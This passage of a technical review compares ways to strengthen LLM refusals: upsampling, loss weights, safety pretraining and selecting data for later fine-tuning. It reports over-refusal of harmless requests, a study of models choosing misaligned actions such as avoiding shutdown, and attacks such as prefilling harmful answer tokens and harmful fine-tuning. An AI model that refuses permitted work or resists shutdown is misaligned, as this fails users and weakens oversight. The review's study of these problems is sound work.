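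Bare statements caused the steepest rise in over-refusal, even though they are the shortest refusals and so make up the smallest share of the tokens. Kim and Kim checked whether length was responsible by cutting the explanations to one sentence, about as long as a bare statement. At 256 examples, over-refusal averaged 30% with these short explanations and 51% with bare statements, so the wording mattered more than the length. They think a stock phrase trains the model to react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants. If so, adding copies of bare statements would probably strengthen that reaction, though the study didn't test copies.

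For each of the Llama and Mistral models, average scores on six tests of general ability differed by at most 1.5 points across the three kinds of refusal. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B over-refused 17% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the direct harmful ones. That is a better balance than any version in the table reached, but it took far more training than a few thousand examples.

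Over-refusal rose even higher in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B for four epochs on its own refusals of harmful political requests. The rate of unsafe replies on a broader set of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%, so the refusals carried over to other subjects. They also carried over to harmless requests, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. These figures compare the original model with the fully trained one, so they don't separate the effect of adding refusals from the effect of repeating them over four epochs.

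### Changing the share alone

The experiment closest to a test of share alone comes from Menezes and colleagues. Their model has 1.7 billion parameters, and before safety training it refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful replies to harmless requests and a varying amount of general data. The refusals and the number of times the model saw them stayed the same, while their share fell as the general data grew:

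| General data | Refusals' share | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Reducing the refusals' share from 76% to 42% cut over-refusal from 32% to 6%, and the model failed to refuse two more harmful requests. Over-refusal rises by two prompts in the last row, but each row comes from a single run, so the rise may be chance. Menezes and colleagues caution that their samples are too small to settle this. The general data could also have helped apart from lowering the refusals' share, because the runs with more of it had more training steps.

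All of these shares are far above 10%, but they describe only a short final stage, which came after the model had trained on 291,223 general examples. Refusals made up about 0.5% of the examples across both stages, so a safety share is hard to interpret unless the developer says which stage it refers to.

Menezes and colleagues tested their final version, which had 48% general data, on larger sets of prompts. It refused 97% of 218 harmful requests and 9% of 184 harmless ones. The score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%, while average scores on classification tasks stayed at about 45%.

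An experimenter could test how upsampling affects refusals by holding the share of refusals at 10% and varying how many are distinct. One model would see 10,000 different refusals once each, and another would see 2,000 refusals five times each, with the same ordinary data. None of these dose studies includes that comparison.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Developers can counter over-refusal by adding training examples that pair harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. In the one-number model of refusals, these are the ordinary examples nearest the boundary, so they should affect the boundary more than requests about holiday plans or spelling.

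*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a direct test on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenters first trained each model only on refusals of adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. They then kept those refusals in the same order and alternated them with an equal number of harmless prompts framed in the same way. The ranges in the table cover different ways of choosing the harmful prompts and, for the disguised harmless requests, two test sets:

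| Measure | 8B, refusals only | 8B, mixed | 3B, refusals only | 3B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2–3% | 5–8% | 1% | 3–7% |
| Refusals of disguised harmless requests | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |

Over-refusal fell by far more than attack success rose, although the mixed models still refused many disguised harmless requests. The experiment both added the lookalikes and halved the share of refusals, and either change could reduce over-refusal. In the Portuguese experiment, ordinary general data also seemed to help. A fairer test would train a second model with the same number of ordinary prompts instead of the lookalikes.

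Menezes and colleagues also upsampled harmless data. In an early attempt, they added many refusals but kept only 200 general examples, and the model refused half of the 34 harmless prompts. Adding 1,500 more general examples reduced this to 8 of 34. The remaining mistakes included refusals to help someone support a friend in crisis. The team then nearly doubled the number of helpful examples, partly by repeating good examples of crisis support, and over-refusal fell to 4 of 34. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 14 to 15 out of 16. The test sets are small, but it is sensible to find out which harmless requests the model refuses and then give similar examples more weight or more places in the batch.

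### Safety text in pretraining

Developers usually teach refusals in fine-tuning, but some researchers have added safety text in pretraining instead. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web dataset. They rewrote moderately harmful pages as educational text and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then rewrote those conversations as articles on why the requested behaviour is wrong.

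All the models then had the same fine-tuning, in which about 10% of the data was refusals, and afterwards almost all harmful requests failed. To see whether this lasted, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems, with no safety data. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, after the mathematics training:

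| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the final model less safe, possibly because it never learned to recognise such text. Each addition made the model safer, and the refusal conversations lowered the rate by 8.5 points. A further method, which tags harmful passages in pretraining and steers the model away from that tag when it writes, brought the rate down to about 8%. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

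These models did about as well as the ordinary one on standard ability tests. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless prompts from PHTest. The experiment also provides little evidence about the right amount of data, because each step added a new kind of text instead of more of the same kind.

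Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model picks up its behaviour from training text about AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For some models they added roughly 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI makes either a good or a bad choice in a high-stakes situation. They tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

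| Training data | Misaligned choices, familiar scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Scenarios are "familiar" if the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The documents about aligned AI had nearly the same effect on new scenarios as on familiar ones, so the model had learned more than specific answers.

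Tice and colleagues call this upsampling, but they mostly added new text. They generated about 11 billion tokens, split almost evenly between good and bad behaviour, and each model trained on 5.5 billion, so each document would have appeared about once in a model's training. The result supports giving 1% of pretraining to varied documents on a subject, but repeating a small collection until it reached 1% could work less well.

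The effect persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 2.15 million conversations, then trained it on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, after the later training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the effect of extra data in one stage can change after the next.

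Adding the aligned documents only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this on an existing model. The documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. The experiment measured which of two written options the model chose, so it doesn't show whether such documents lead to more refusals or more over-refusal.

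### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a released chatbot on their own task, which can weaken its refusals even if the task is harmless. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this on three chatbots and seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. Higher learning rates usually improved task scores but damaged safety more.

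The usual remedy is to mix some safety data into the task data. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which came to between about 70 and 100 per run. They drew the examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. Their own method, DataRx, picks refusals of the harmful requests on which the chatbot's current answer is furthest from a refusal. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks, in per cent:

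| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Random from Aegis | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Random from BeaverTails | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| DataRx from Aegis | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| DataRx from BeaverTails | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

The random examples from BeaverTails made all three chatbots less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality examples. Safety datasets can include harmful answers as well as refusals, but DataRx selects only from refusals, which explains much of its advantage on this dataset. A simpler method that keeps only refusals and balances them across types of harm achieved about two thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection. Developers should therefore check a safety dataset for harmful answers before upsampling it, because upsampling would repeat those too.

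The difficulty of the examples also mattered. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those the chatbot already refused and those it answered. They paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. In all three cases, training on the requests the chatbot had answered protected it better than training on those it had refused. When there is room for only a few safety examples, extra copies of requests that a model already refuses would probably be a poor choice.

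The protection varied by task. Adding random Aegis data lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 77% to 16% when the model was trained on WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test, but only from 82% to 81% when it was trained on coding and from 68% to 67% on translation. Token counts may explain part of this. If a refusal has 40 target tokens and a multiple-choice answer has two, one refusal per 100 answers makes up 17% of the tokens, but one per 100 programs of 400 tokens each makes up only 0.1%. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, because its rate after training on coding fell from 21% to 3%.

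Adding this little safety data usually changed task accuracy by no more than about 2%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data in the mathematics task, which changed both the number of distinct examples and their share of the training data. The safer versions generally refused more harmless XSTest prompts. A little Aegis data made attacks succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes raised the success rate again. Adding more randomly chosen BeaverTails data made the chatbots steadily less safe.

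### What developers disclose

Developers of released models rarely publish enough detail for others to copy their safety mix. The Llama 2 report gives only rounded totals for its experiment on the amount of safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's approach mostly in words. To reduce false refusals, Meta added harmless prompts closely related to the adversarial ones, with helpful answers. It also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and adjusted the balance of safety and helpfulness data to the size of the model. A scatter plot compares many such mixes by their rates of unsafe replies and false refusals. Copying one would also require its share of safety data, the number of distinct examples and the number of repeats.

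Tice and colleagues did their own fine-tuning with the published training data of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The first stage of that data has about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations (7%), and the next stage has about 26,000 safety pairs among 270,000 preference pairs (nearly 10%). These totals don't separate refusals from helpful answers to harmless requests, and they don't give the share of tokens. If all 150,000 safety examples were 40-token refusals and the other answers had 400 tokens each, refusals would make up less than 1% of the target tokens in the first stage.

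Menezes and colleagues disclose more than most researchers do, including the number of refusals, helpful examples and general examples for each version, the kind of example they repeated, and the attempts that failed. They also published their code, raw data and training logs, so others can calculate the token shares and count the repeats.

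## Experiments on the weight given to safety losses

Developers can also strengthen refusals without changing the training data, by giving the safety loss more weight. Several methods of this kind make models harder to attack, but the coefficient in a paper's formula rarely matches the actual emphasis on refusals. In one experiment, the stated weight of 0.2 was actually a sampling share. A brief search found no study that compares a safety loss weight with upsampling at matched settings.

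### Fixed coefficients

The simplest method averages the loss separately over the safety examples (L_S) and over all other examples (L_U), then combines the two averages:

α·L_S + (1 − α)·L_U

Here α is the target share if each average counts every example equally. Some papers write L_U + λ·L_S instead, which gives the safety examples a share of λ/(1 + λ). Neither coefficient is a loss weight on individual examples. For refusals to make up 10% of the objective, the developer needs a loss weight of 5, an α of 0.10 or a λ of 0.11. Setting λ to 5 by mistake would give refusals 83% of the objective.

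Computing separate averages also requires safety examples at every step. If each step uses 50 refusals and 50 other examples, the model trains on each of the 2,000 refusals 49 times during one pass over the other data. Upsampling refusals to 10% of the examples would give the same objective while repeating each refusal only about five times.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, set α to 0.2 when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Half the time, they inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to refuse from there. The ordinary examples were harmless requests with the original model's answers.

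According to the paper's appendix, the researchers applied α by drawing 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones for each batch, so safety examples made up 20% of every batch. Although the paper's formula shows α as a weight on the loss, the experiment used a sampling quota and did not multiply any loss. Over 10 epochs, the model trained on each safety example 10 times.

Training made several attacks less successful. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that adds an optimised string to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results compare the trained model with the original at a single value of α, so they don't separate the effect of the 20% share from the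 effect of the unusual examples.

If the code averages the loss over tokens, the real share also depends on the length of the refusals. The share was probably near 20%, because Llama 2's refusals are long. One that Qi and colleagues quote has 325 tokens.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) did vary the coefficient, giving safety data a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 relative to ordinary medical data under a fixed training budget. Moderate weights made the model safer without reducing its medical ability, while larger ones made it safer still but reduced that ability by increasing amounts. The paper calls this weight a data-composition parameter, so it too may be a sampling share. All the nonzero weights are well above a 10% target.

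### The first tokens of an answer

Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its answer. Qi and colleagues showed this with base models, which have had no safety training. When they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A developer might therefore want to emphasise only the first few words in training. Upsampling repeats the whole answer, so it can do this only if the developer masks the rest of each copy.

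Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, weighted individual tokens in refusals. The weight on a token is

(p* / p_ref)^(1/τ)

where p* is the probability that a safety-trained model gives the token and p_ref is the probability under a reference model. Words such as "cannot" get larger weights because safety training makes them more likely. With the paper's setting of τ = 5, the weights are mild. A token that safety training makes 100 times as likely gets a weight of 2.5, and a weight of 5 would require a factor of 3,125.

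The full objective also includes an unlearning loss, which lowers the probability of known harmful answers:

α·(weighted refusal loss + unlearning loss) + (1 − α)·L_U

Zhao and colleagues compared it with a version that had no token weights:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, unweighted | Llama 3 8B, weighted | Gemma 2 2B, unweighted | Gemma 2 2B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that supply the start of an answer | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
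| Attacks over several turns | 48.9% | 44.7% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 40.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

The token weights made both kinds of attack less successful but raised over-refusal. The two models have identical over-refusal rates, so one pair may be a copying error. The formula doesn't keep the average token weight at 1, so the weights could also have raised the refusals' total share of the objective. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the choice of tokens caused the gain.

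Qi and colleagues used the first tokens differently, to protect a chatbot while someone else fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed these tokens most, and after only six steps the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their method replaces the usual loss on each token with

−(2/β)·log σ(β·log(p/p₀))

where σ is the logistic function, p is the model's current probability for the training token and p₀ is the original chatbot's. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

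2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. Once the probability has grown tenfold, the factor is 0.89 for β = 0.1 but only 0.02 for β = 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried the same β for every token:

| β | Attack success after harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy after mathematics fine-tuning |
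|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 throughout | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Larger for the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens gave better results on both measures than using a β of 0.5 on every token. The method also needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10 steps. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time without the warm-up and 4.6% with it. The constraint has no effect at the start, when every factor is 1, yet Adam's first steps are already close to full size.

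In some cases the warm-up lowered the attack success rate much more than the constraint did. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, the rate was 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 23.1% with the constraint alone. Adding the warm-up lowered these to 3.8% and 3.2%. A comparison of loss weights can therefore be misleading if only one method has a warm-up.

### Example weights learned by a second optimisation

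Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can look for the weights that make the trained model do best on safe data. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, state this as one optimisation inside another. The inner problem trains a model on N examples with weights σ_i:

θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N)·Σ σ_i(ω)·ℓ_i(θ)

The outer problem chooses the numbers ω that set the weights, so that θ*(ω) has the lowest average loss on a separate safe dataset. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every set of weights. The version in their main experiments takes a shortcut:

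1. Start from a safety-trained model and give every fine-tuning example the same weight.
2. At each step, draw a safe example and a fine-tuning example j. Update the model with the gradient (1 − γ)·∇ℓ_safe + γ·σ_j·∇ℓ_j.
3. Lower the weight of example j by an amount that grows with the model's loss on it.
4. After training, rank the examples by weight, keep the top 80% and fine-tune the original model on them with the ordinary loss.

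Because of the last step, SEAL uses its learned weights to keep or drop examples, not as loss weights. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes selection as a hard version of reweighting in which a weight of zero removes an example.

The coefficient γ is also hard to interpret. For Llama 3 8B, Shen and colleagues started it at 0 and raised it by 0.03 per epoch over three epochs. The weights σ_i add up to 1 over about 112,000 examples, so each starts at roughly 0.000009. If the code follows the formula without rescaling, the model in step 2 learns almost entirely from safe data. SEAL would then mostly rank examples by how badly a model trained on safe data predicts them.

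The fine-tuning data contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on everything, and the table shows how often it preferred the former:

| Method, Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the data | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| All the data plus 2–3% safety examples | 64.5% | 54.2% |
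| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3% | 53.9% |
| SEAL plus safety examples | 77.3% | 53.9% |

Selection and added safety data worked better together than separately, but SEAL's advantage over random selection depended on how much data it kept. In tests on another model, Merlinite 7B, keeping a random 20% of the data improved safety by 15.2 points and keeping SEAL's top 20% improved it by 14.2 to 14.5, probably because less fine-tuning does less damage whichever examples remain. When they kept 80%, SEAL improved safety by 15.7 to 19.1 points and random selection by 5.0. Keeping 80% also suits a dataset in which about 20% of the examples are potentially unsafe, since a perfect ranking would remove nearly all of them.

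### Weights from losses and gradients

A safety-trained model's own predictions can also set the weights. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, studied companies that fine-tune a chatbot on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. For each example, they compare the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal:

r_i = log(p(answer) / p(refusal))

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)

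where the sum runs over the batch. For a harmful request, a safe model should find the refusal more likely, so the example gets a small weight. The model recalculates the weights at every step.

Before the customer's data arrives, the company prepares the model by minimising

L_align + λ_t·L_sharp + λ_refusal·L_refusal

The first term is the loss on ordinary refusals. The second makes harmful examples less able to change the model, and a formula sets λ_t at each step. The third trains the model to keep refusing after a small simulated attack. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems:

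| Method | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the L_sharp term | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With example weights as well | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With the L_refusal term as well | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The example weights cut harmful replies by about two thirds but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. As written, the score r also falls as an answer gets longer, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues assume that answers have similar lengths.

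This scheme would be a poor way to emphasise refusals. If a training example is a refusal, its probability is similar to that of the standard refusal, so r is near zero. An ordinary answer to a harmless request should have a much higher r and therefore a larger weight.

Other methods compare gradients. A small SGD step on an example changes the loss on safe data by approximately −η times the dot product of the two gradients, so a positive dot product means that the example helps. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method by He and colleagues that scores example z by

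g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

where g_harm is the gradient on harmful answers and g_safe is the gradient on refusals of the same requests. The method uses only the first ten tokens of each response. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless-looking examples with the highest scores raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

*GradShield* (2026) replaces the loss on safe data with a safety score and checks whether training on an example would lower that score. To save computation, it calculates the gradients once, on the original model, and uses a single safety prompt. The paper reports that this works well in practice. Liang and colleagues' survey of reweighting methods also describes ADAPT, which weights examples by how closely their text representations match a chosen reference set instead of comparing gradients.

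*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) selects examples by the length of their gradients and ignores direction. It first drops examples with very low or very high loss, which leaves about 68%, and then picks those whose gradient length is closest to the median. Across four settings, attacks succeeded 2.7% to 6.6% of the time, and average task scores ranged from 57.1 to 59.3. The least-noise sampling rule for SGD instead draws examples with long gradients more often. If the paper's method were applied to the safety data itself, it could also remove the hard refusals that protected chatbots best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

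### Penalties that copying cannot reproduce

Some safety coefficients multiply a penalty for changing the model, not the loss on a set of examples. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) combines both. A separate safety classifier reads each training answer in chunks and estimates the probability V that the answer is safe so far. The loss on each token is

V·(ordinary loss) + (1 − V)·λ·KL

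where KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original chatbot. The model therefore learns normally from safe passages and stays close to its old behaviour on unsafe ones.

After ordinary fine-tuning on a fully harmful dataset, Llama 3.2 1B gave safe answers to 3.3% of one set of harmful requests. The figure was 89.4% with the new loss and 79.2% with a filter that removes whole examples. The experiment changed the weight on the ordinary loss and added the penalty at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

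Adding copies of the training data can't reproduce this penalty. The model starts fine-tuning identical to the original chatbot, so the penalty's gradient is zero at first for any λ, whereas extra copies of a refusal push the model towards that refusal from the first step. As the model drifts from the original, the penalty pulls it back towards the original's full range of predictions, which a fixed set of written answers doesn't contain.

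However, new samples can also provide a KL penalty. If a developer trains on the original chatbot's answers to many prompts, the average loss equals this penalty plus a constant. Qi and colleagues did this with their harmless requests to keep the model's behaviour stable. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in *Shape it Up!*. The method also needs fresh answers, because repeating a few would teach the model those particular answers.

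The size of λ doesn't guarantee safety either. *Shape it Up!* proves that the rate of harmful answers rises by at most √(2ε) plus a term for the classifier's mistakes. Here ε is the drift that actually occurs, and even a drift of 0.02 allows an increase of 20 percentage points.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead penalises changes to the internal directions that the model uses to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened these directions as attack success rose, and the penalty slowed both changes. The penalty's coefficient controls the balance between safety and usefulness, but it can't be converted into a target share for refusals.

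### Reading the coefficients

To read a coefficient as the emphasis on refusals, a developer also needs to know the optimizer and the batch size. The papers that describe their training in most detail used these settings:

| Experiment | Optimizer | Batch size | Learning rate | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, safety mix | AdamW | 16 + 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | α = 0.2 |
| Qi and colleagues, first tokens | AdamW | 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (Llama), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (Gemma) | Four patterns of β |
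| Zhao and colleagues | AdamW | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | α = 0.2, τ = 5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Adam | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Several shares of data kept |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AdamW | 16 (10 for Gemma) | 5 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Parts added one at a time |

None of these descriptions of the optimizer mentions gradient clipping. This omission matters most for Zhao and colleagues, because a batch of two could easily contain only one kind of example.

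The same value of α can also mean different things in different papers. Qi and colleagues used an α of 0.2 to make safety examples a fifth of each batch, while Zhao and colleagues applied an α of 0.2 to both the refusal loss and the unlearning loss. At the start of training, before any token weights, the gradients of their refusal, unlearning and ordinary losses have coefficients of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so refusals have a sixth of the total weight. The unlearning gradient then shrinks as harmful answers become less likely, which raises the refusals' share even though α stays the same.

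### The nearest comparisons with added safety data

*Shape it Up!* has the closest thing to a direct comparison. It mixed mathematics problems, harmful examples and safety examples in a ratio of 9:1:1, so safety examples made up 9.1% of the data, close to the 10% target for refusals. The table shows how several methods did with Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | Safe answers, HEx-PHI | Safe answers, AdvBench | Mathematics accuracy |
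|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the whole mix | 73.9% | 89.5% | 35.0% |
| Filter for harmful examples | 83.3% | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| SEAL | 13.0% | 15.8% | 34.2% |
| First-token constraint | 44.6% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| Classifier-weighted loss with KL penalty | 86.1% | 97.5% | 35.1% |

Training on safety examples with an ordinary loss worked well, and only some of the more elaborate methods did better. But each method kept the hyperparameters from its own released code, so some of the differences may come from tuning. The first-token constraint reduced accuracy far more here than in Qi and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points. SEAL used the safety examples only to rank the other data and didn't train the final model on them. None of the methods simply multiplied the loss on the safety examples, so the comparison doesn't test whether upweighting that loss would work as well as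 adding more copies of the examples.

Nguyen and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison. Their example weights, without the extra refusal loss, gave 4.4% harmful replies and 13.8% accuracy. Lisa, a method that alternates between customer data and safety examples while limiting changes to the model, gave 5.9% harmful replies and 9.2% accuracy. The weighted model had also received different safety training beforehand, which accounts for much of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

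*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) tested changing the loss weights on malicious examples and a form of data augmentation. Each reduced over-refusal compared with a model trained only for safety. The augmentation also made the model less safe, and using both methods gave the best balance. The augmentation created new data, so it wasn't upsampling.

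Qi and colleagues' safety mix would be a convenient starting point for comparing upweighting with upsampling. Their batches contain 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones. Drawing 4 and 76 instead, with loss weights of 4 and 0.84, would give the same objective. Over the same 160 steps, training would use each safety example 2.5 times instead of 10.
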